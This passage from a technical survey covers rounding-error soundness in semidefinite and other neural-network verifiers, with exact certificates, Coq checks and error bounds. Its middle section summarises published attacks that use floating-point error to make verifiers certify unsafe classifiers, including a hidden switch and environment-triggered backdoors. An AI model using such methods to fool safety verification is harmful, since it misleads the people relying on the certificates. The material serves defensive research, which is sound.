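Repairing $G$ takes more work than repairing multipliers, because $G$ must satisfy a system of linear equations and remain positive semidefinite. Jansson and colleagues fix most of its entries, use interval arithmetic to find ranges for the others that contain a solution to the equations, and then check the eigenvalues of every matrix within those ranges. In the median case, this took 2.4 times as long as solving the program, and it produced no finite bound for any of the 32 ill-posed problems. Repairing $G$ is useful for proving that a relaxation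 is loose, as with the exact matrix for the neuron on $[-5,1]$, but a safety proof does not require it.

Every run of the network gives a feasible $G$, so if a solver reports that the lifted program has no feasible point, either the solver has failed numerically or a constraint is invalid. The report is therefore not a valid proof, though it would seem to prove every claim about the network. *VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2013) describes a MATLAB toolbox for checking such reports. It computes rigorous bounds on optimal values and verifies certificates of infeasibility, taking all rounding errors into account.

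### Bounding an eigenvalue despite rounding

An ordinary eigenvalue routine returns an approximation, so it cannot supply $\delta$ on its own. One can set $\delta$ slightly above the routine's estimate, then prove that $\delta$ is large enough by proving that $A=\delta I-M$ is positive definite.

In exact arithmetic, the Cholesky decomposition can show that a symmetric matrix $A$ has no negative eigenvalues. It computes an upper triangular matrix $U$ with $A=U^TU$ one column at a time, taking a square root for each diagonal entry. If $A$ has a negative eigenvalue, the calculation fails, for example because it needs the square root of a negative number. With rounding, however, it can succeed even if $A$ has a slightly negative eigenvalue.

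Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, calculates how negative that eigenvalue can be. For a matrix with $m$ rows in double precision, success guarantees that every eigenvalue is greater than $-s$, where

$$s=\frac{(m+1)\,u}{1-2(m+1)\,u}\;\mathrm{tr}(A),\qquad u=2^{-53},$$

plus a tiny term for numbers too small to represent normally. The test therefore subtracts $s$ from every diagonal entry first, rounding down, and then runs an ordinary Cholesky decomposition. If the decomposition succeeds, $A$ itself is positive definite.

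For the digit classifier, with $m=1085$ and diagonal entries of about 1, the safety margin $s$ is about $1.3\times10^{-10}$, far below typical solver tolerances. Rump also derives smaller margins for matrices with many zeros, such as those of deep networks without constraints between distant layers.

The matrix from step 2 has intervals as entries. Rump's test covers all the matrices within these intervals by taking the matrix of midpoints and subtracting a second number from its diagonal. This number is an upper bound on the norm of the matrix of half-widths. This works because changing a symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most the norm of the change. The test still needs only one decomposition, which any standard library routine can perform.

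The test can prove that a matrix is positive definite, but not that a singular matrix is positive semidefinite, since an arbitrarily small change could give such a matrix a negative eigenvalue. In DeepSDP, $M$ is singular whenever $d$ is the smallest bound provable from those constraints. The corrected bound avoids this problem by allowing $\delta$ to be a small positive number.

### Certificates made of fractions

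Some uses require a certificate that anyone can check in exact arithmetic. DeepSDP multipliers are easy to convert into one because they only have to satisfy sign conditions and the matrix inequality. One can replace them with nearby fractions and recheck the inequality.

The six-neuron network has the certified bound $3/\sqrt2$, and its best multipliers are irrational. They belong to a family. For any $t>0$, the multipliers $\lambda_i=1/t$ for the neurons and $\mu=3/(2t)$ for the disc prove the bound

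$$\frac{0.75}{t}+1.5\,t .$$

The best choice is $t=1/\sqrt2\approx0.7071$. Choosing $t=\tfrac7{10}$ instead gives exactly $\tfrac{297}{140}\approx2.12143$, a loss of about 0.0001, and the certificate becomes

$$\frac{297}{140}-\sum_{i=1}^6y_i=\frac{15}{14}\,(1-\|x\|^2)-\frac{10}{7}\sum_{i=1}^6y_i(y_i-z_i)+\frac{10}{7}\sum_{i=1}^6\Bigl(y_i-\frac{z_i}{2}-\frac{7}{20}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The network still contains an irrational number, because unit vectors 120 degrees apart have coordinates of $\pm\sqrt3/2$. A stored network would use an approximation, and the certificate has to hold for that network. If the stored value is 0.866, then $\sum_iz_i^2=3x_1^2+2.999824\,x_2^2$ instead of the $3\|x\|^2$ used in the identity. The difference adds a small nonnegative term to the right-hand side, so the bound of $\tfrac{297}{140}$ still holds. With 0.8661, the term would be negative, and the proof would need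 a slightly larger $\mu$.

Strict feasibility guarantees that a nearby exact certificate exists. Suppose the solver's multipliers give a matrix with largest eigenvalue at most $\delta>0$, and a second set gives a bound $d_0$ and a matrix with largest eigenvalue at most $-\rho<0$. The weighted average that puts the weight $\delta/(\rho+\delta)$ on the second set satisfies the matrix inequality exactly, and the bound changes by

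$$\frac{\delta\,(d_0-d)}{\rho+\delta}.$$

The false certificate with $d=0.999$ can be repaired using $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and $d_0=3$, for which $\rho=0.8$ is valid. Mixing these values into the certificate with a weight of about 0.08% gives an exact proof that $y\le1.0007$. This bound is slightly weaker than the corrected bound of 1.000002, but the matrix inequality itself now holds. DeepSDP is strictly feasible for every ReLU network on a box, so this repair is always available.

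### Rounding sum-of-squares certificates

Higher-order certificates from the Lasserre hierarchy are harder to round, because the coefficients on the two sides of a polynomial identity must agree exactly. Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, introduced the standard method, which rounds the solver's matrix to fractions and then projects it onto the set of matrices that satisfy the coefficient equations. If the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix is larger than the total distance that rounding and projection move it, the result is still positive semidefinite. The method works only if a positive definite solution exists.

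The polynomial $(x^2-2)^2=x^4-4x^2+4$ shows what happens otherwise. The matrices that represent it in terms of $1$, $x$ and $x^2$ are

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&0&a\\0&-4-2a&0\\a&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The middle entry requires $a\le-2$, while the other two diagonal entries require $a^2\le4$. Only $a=-2$ satisfies both, so a solver's answer of $-1.9999999$ or $-2.0000001$ is invalid, and projection does not move it to $-2$. Adding 0.01 to the polynomial raises the upper left entry to 4.01, which makes every $a$ between about $-2.0025$ and $-2$ valid. In a verification problem, raising $d$ slightly can likewise allow a range of valid solutions.

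*Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016), which studies a sphere-packing problem, leaves room for the solver's numerical errors in advance. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of each matrix to exceed a chosen positive number, which makes the bound slightly worse.

Sometimes no positive definite solution exists. Monniaux's *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (2009) showed that reducing systems of polynomial inequalities to semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems on which numerical methods fail. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) confirms that rounding and projection fails without strict feasibility. In such cases, Cafuta, Klep and Povh use a form of facial reduction to obtain a smaller program, then round its solution. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) describes the same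 sequence of steps for geometric bounds.

Exact certificates are possible for large semidefinite programs too. *A Hierarchy of Exact Lower Bounds on the Laughlin Spectral Gap* (2026) computes them for a quantum physics problem whose equations are highly redundant and badly conditioned. It publishes one certificate along with code that verifies it. Its algorithm also requires strict feasibility.

### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

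A rigorous calculation can still go wrong if the program performing it has a bug. A proof assistant such as Coq reduces this risk by checking every logical step with a small, well-studied core program. The solver itself does not need to be verified, because Coq only has to check the certificate it returns.

To check a polynomial certificate, Coq has to prove that the two sides of the identity are equal and that the squares and multipliers have the right form. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) describes how Coq proves the equality by rewriting both sides in a standard form and comparing them. The identity for the six-neuron network is small enough to check this way.

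When a solver's output is in floating point, the two sides do not match exactly. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) keeps the difference as a remainder polynomial and uses Coq to compute a lower bound on it over the permitted set. For example, if every variable lies between $-1$ and $1$, the remainder is at least minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Lowering the claimed bound by that amount gives a valid proof without projection. The same approach could complete Azuma and colleagues' order-2 certificate for two neurons, in which the coefficients were off by about $10^{-8}$.

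Exact fractions can become very long when the matrices are large. In *ValidSDP*, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023) call checking with exact rational arithmetic "simple but costly". Their Coq tactic, from *A reflexive tactic for polynomial positivity using numerical solvers and floating-point computations* (2017), instead uses floating-point calculations within the proof. This makes larger certificates practical to check, provided the proof accounts for rounding errors.

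None of the semidefinite network verifiers in the preceding sections is known to apply these checks to its certificates. Dathathri and colleagues come close, because their method converts arbitrary multipliers into a bound. Their formula is the correction above when $\kappa=0$, every variable is rescaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, and $R$ is the number of inputs and neurons. But they compute the final eigenvalue with an ordinary SciPy routine, which introduces rounding error. They call this decomposition exact to distinguish it from the approximate Lanczos method.

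Rump's test could close this gap. For a network with about 10,000 activations, the full matrix would need roughly 0.8 GB, which is manageable for one final check. The rounding error in a good eigenvalue routine is usually tiny, so the test would probably change few of the published verdicts. Without it, the published percentages count images as certified without a proof that the numerical error is small enough.

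## The difference between the network in the proof and the network that runs

A certificate, even one checked in exact arithmetic, is a theorem about a function $f$ on the real numbers. A computer running the network rounds the result of nearly every multiplication and addition, so it computes a slightly different function $\hat f$. The certificate proves that $c^Tf(x)\le d$, but $c^T\hat f(x)$ may exceed $d$.

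With rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. The usual 32-bit numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so they can represent $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$ but not $2^{24}+1$. Adding the same three numbers in two orders therefore gives

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}\ \to\ 0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1\ \to\ 1 .$$

The order a library uses can depend on the processor and the batch size. *TAO* (2025) adds that fused operations and scheduling can change a network's output from one run to the next.

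A network with one hidden neuron is enough to separate the proof from the program. Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2^{24})$ and $f(x)=y-2^{24}$ for $x$ in $[0,1.5]$. In real arithmetic $f(x)=x$, and with $z=x+2^{24}$ the identity

$$1.5-f(x)=\tfrac23\,x(1.5-x)+\tfrac23(1.5-x)^2-(y-z)$$

is an exact certificate for $f(x)\le 1.5$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1.5$ rounds to $2^{24}+2$, so the running network outputs 2 at $x=1.5$.

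### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained one small convolutional classifier on digits and another on photos, and left both unaltered. For each test image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the permitted changes for an image that the running network misclassified. They tried 32 images per data set on five implementations of the convolutional layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes in its 64 cases, while the other four implementations had between 8 and 18 each.

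Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that propagates linear bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so its relaxation gap prevented this attack from working. To make CROWN certify an image falsely, they had to build a special network. CROWN merges always-active neurons into the next layer, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but produces different rounding errors from the running network. The semidefinite verifier of Boyer and colleagues also removes always-active neurons by substitution, so it could have the same weakness.

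In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network with a neuron that outputs 1 or 0 depending on the order in which the terms of a sum are added. They used it as a hidden switch in a digit classifier, where a small change to one corner pixel shifts every predicted label. That change is within the permitted radius of every test image, so the correct adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure Tjeng and colleagues found for the classifier without the switch.

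In this attack, the running network adds the terms in the order that gives the right answer, and the error occurs inside the solver. Checking a certificate with outward rounding, as described in the previous section, would prevent it. Zombori and colleagues also found that random changes to the weights, of relative size $10^{-9}$, were a simple defence against their construction. The changes left the accuracy unchanged and disabled the switch about half the time. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify then detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

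In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked certified radii, the distances from an input within which a classifier's label is supposed to stay the same. Rounding errors can make a computed radius slightly too large, so they searched for misclassified inputs just inside it, without altering the network or the original input. They succeeded over 50% of the time against random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time against a digit-classification network certified by bound propagation. These rates count an attack as successful if the distance between the two inputs, as computed with rounding, is within the radius. When they required the true distance to be within it, the rates were lower but still above zero.

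Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions, to isolate the effect of rounding in the running network. The certifier multiplies a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by the input radius and compares the result with the predicted class's lead. For three ordinary 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

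He then changed the biases so that very large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the clothing and photo classifiers, it refuted 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images.

Murray also describes backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the numerical precision, rather than by an input. A proof in real arithmetic cannot detect such a backdoor, because the real-valued function does not contain it.

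| Attack | Verifier and its method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | MIPVerify, mixed-integer programming | 82 of 320 searches succeeded |
| Jia and Rinard | CROWN, linear bounds | fooled only by a specially built network |
| Zombori and colleagues | MIPVerify | reported 4.38% error instead of 100% |
| Zombori and colleagues | Neurify, intervals and linear programming | called all 1,000 unsafe cases safe |
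| Zombori and colleagues | nnenum, geometric sets | called 180 of 980 unsafe cases safe |
| Zombori and colleagues | RefinePoly, linear bounds and mixed-integer programming | called 33 of 980 unsafe cases safe |
| Zombori and colleagues | ReluVal, symbolic intervals | not fooled by a small test network |
| Jin and colleagues | a bound-propagation verifier | up to 15% of attacks succeeded |
| Murray | exact Lipschitz certifier | false certificates at tiny radii, or with altered biases |

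Zombori and colleagues call their tests of the last four verifiers in their group preliminary. None of the verifiers in the table uses semidefinite programming, so there is no direct evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against DeepSDP. But its certificates have no special protection against them, since they also concern the real-valued function.

### Adding the rounding error to the bound

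The most direct remedy is to compute a number $E$ for which $|c^T\hat f(x)-c^Tf(x)|\le E$ at every $x$ in $X$ that the computer can represent. The certificate then gives

$$c^T\hat f(x)\le d+E .$$

The calculation starts with one dot product, $w\cdot x=\sum_iw_ix_i$ with $n$ terms. Rounding the result of one operation multiplies it by a factor between $1-u$ and $1+u$, where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. Each product $w_ix_i$ is rounded once when it is formed and at most $n-1$ times as part of a partial sum. It therefore picks up at most $n$ such factors, and

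$$|\mathrm{fl}(w\cdot x)-w\cdot x|\le\gamma_n\sum_i|w_i||x_i|,\qquad\gamma_n=(1+u)^n-1 .$$

Here $\mathrm{fl}$ is the computed value, and the bound omits a tiny term for results very close to zero. The argument doesn't depend on the order of summation, so the bound holds for every order.

If a neuron reads 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and its weights are at most 0.05 in absolute value, the absolute values of the pixel-weight products sum to at most 39.2. The bound on the neuron's rounding error also depends on the number format.

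| Format | $u$ | $\gamma_{784}$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $2^{-11}$ | 0.47 | 18 |
| 32-bit | $2^{-24}$ | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0018 |
| 64-bit | $2^{-53}$ | $8.7\times10^{-14}$ | $3.4\times10^{-12}$ |

The error scales with the absolute values of the terms, not with their sum, so it can be large relative to the result when large terms cancel. For the three-term sum above, the error bound is about 6 and the actual error is 1, the same size as the correct result, 1.

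The next layer receives slightly wrong inputs and adds errors of its own. Let $r_k$ be an upper bound on $\|x^k\|$ over the input set, and let $D_k$ bound the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer $k$. If the input is stored exactly, $D_0=0$. For ReLU networks, Murray's recursion is

$$D_{k+1}=\bigl(\|W^k\|+\kappa_k\,\|\,|W^k|\,\|\bigr)D_k+\kappa_k\,\|\,|W^k|\,\|\,r_k+u\,\|b^k\|,$$

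again without the minute term. The matrix $|W^k|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, and $\kappa_k=(1+u)^{n_k+1}-1$ for a layer with $n_k$ inputs, because adding the bias causes one more rounding. The ReLU itself causes no rounding error and never increases the distance between two vectors. A smooth activation function such as $\tanh$ would need an extra term. The recursion also assumes that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold, so Murray checks this at each layer.

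At the output, let $c$ compare two classes. The two scores have separate rounding errors, which need not cancel, and this gives

$$E=\|c^TW^L\|D_L+\kappa_L\,\|\,|c|^T|W^L|\,\|\,(r_L+D_L)+u\,|c|^T|b^L| .$$

For the one-neuron network with bias $2^{24}$, the formula gives $E\approx4$ and a corrected bound of 5.5. The running network's output never exceeds 2, so the bound is valid but loose.

DeepSDP needs this correction only once, because $d$ already covers the whole input set in real arithmetic. Murray has to subtract two errors because his certificate starts from the lead that the running network computes at the centre of the input set. He converts that lead to real arithmetic to use the Lipschitz constant, then converts the result back at the perturbed input.

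He tested the method on six 32-bit networks. Besides the worst-case version, he tried one that also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic on each test input and replaces some of the worst-case estimates with measurements. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified.

| Data | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Partly measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
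| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photos | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The photo classifier has the same architecture as the one for 62 classes of characters but loses far more certificates. Murray attributes this to the size of its inputs, which are 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the character classifier. His method rejected every false certificate from his attacks, but in 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing.

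### Error terms inside the constraints

A second remedy gives the semidefinite program the rounding errors directly. Let $z$ now be the exact weighted sum of the previous layer's computed outputs plus the bias, and let $\tau$ bound the error in computing it. The neuron's computed output is $\hat y=\max(0,z+e)$ for some $|e|\le\tau$. Since $\hat y$ is either 0 or $z+e$, we have $\hat y(\hat y-z)=\hat ye$, and the ReLU conditions become

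$$\hat y\ge0,\qquad\hat y\ge z-\tau,\qquad\hat y(\hat y-z-\tau)\le0 .$$

These three inequalities describe exactly the outputs that are possible with errors of size at most $\tau$. They are quadratic in $(z,\hat y)$, so they can be included in the matrix $Q$ in the same way as the original constraints. For one neuron on $[-1,1]$, the certified bound rises from 1 to $1+\tau$.

Other constraints need the same treatment. The equation $y=z$ for an always-active neuron becomes $-\tau\le\hat y-z\le\tau$, so its multiplier loses its free sign. Pairwise slope constraints can fail, because two neurons with equal pre-activations may have different rounding errors. If $|\hat y_i-\hat y_j|$ is at most $B$, a valid replacement is

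$$(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)\bigl(\hat y_i-\hat y_j-(z_i-z_j)\bigr)\le2\tau B .$$

The pre-activation bounds must also cover the computed values, and the rounding error of the output layer still has to be added to $d$.

This version could be tighter than the first remedy because the program tracks how each error affects the chosen output, while the recursion uses the worst direction at every layer. No published semidefinite verifier is known to use it. Results for linear bounds are discouraging. GPUPoly, a verifier in the ERAN toolkit, includes rounding errors at every step of its analysis. In Murray's tests, its 32-bit version verified almost nothing on four of five image networks. A more generous variant, which undercounts the errors and so is not fully sound, kept 99.6% of the real-arithmetic result for digits but only between 1.3% and 70% for the other four. Murray attributes this to the individual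 error terms compounding across the width and depth of the network. DeepSDP couples the neurons differently, so it may behave differently.

### Verifying the program that runs

One can also change the network to make its arithmetic predictable. If all weights and neuron outputs are integers multiplied by fixed scales, sums are exact as long as they fit into the available memory, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Jia and Rinard suggest a related design that still uses floating-point hardware. It restricts weights and neuron outputs to coarse grids, so that the correct sums are multiples of a step more than twice as large as any possible rounding error. Rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of that step then removes the error.

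The verifier has to analyse this quantised network, because its outputs differ from those of the original. DeepSDP could do so using the constraints above with $\tau=s/2$, which is valid because rounding a ReLU output to a grid of spacing $s$ changes it by at most $s/2$.

Other tools translate the network into a C program and verify its floating-point operations directly. According to Murray, the networks in one benchmark for this approach have at most 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of its problems. Such a proof also applies only to the operations it models. Zombori and colleagues point out that if the hardware can group a sum in different ways, the proof must cover every grouping. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. A faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip can invalidate a proof that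 was correct for the original program.

### When a margin is enough

If a rival class leads by at most $d$ in real arithmetic, the running network is safe whenever $d+E<0$. With $d=-0.5$ and $E=0.01$, for example, it is safe despite rounding. The true lead may be well below $d$ because of the relaxation gap, which often leaves extra room for rounding error. But the size of that gap is usually unknown, so a proof can't use it in place of $E$. Murray failed to refute any certificate for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic at the standard radii, which suggests that most of these certificates have enough room for rounding error.

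A margin chosen without computing $E$ does not guarantee anything about the network that runs. Jin and colleagues found rounding errors ranging from $10^{-13}$ to $10^3$, and some of their attacks still worked after they reduced the certified radius by 0.1. A fixed threshold on the scores also fails, because whoever supplies the network can rescale its outputs. If the supplier is not trusted, $E$ has to be computed from the actual weights and biases. At the standard radii, Murray's bound certified none of the networks with altered biases.

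The margin also disappears when a user searches for the largest radius a verifier will certify, since $d$ is then close to zero. The same can happen with the invariant square for the neural controller. Fazlyab and colleagues reported the largest square they could certify, so the bound on the next state may lie at its edge, and a rounding error could carry the state outside. Certifying that the next state stays inside a slightly smaller square would fix this. The margin only has to cover one step's rounding error, because the state is back inside the original square when the next step begins.
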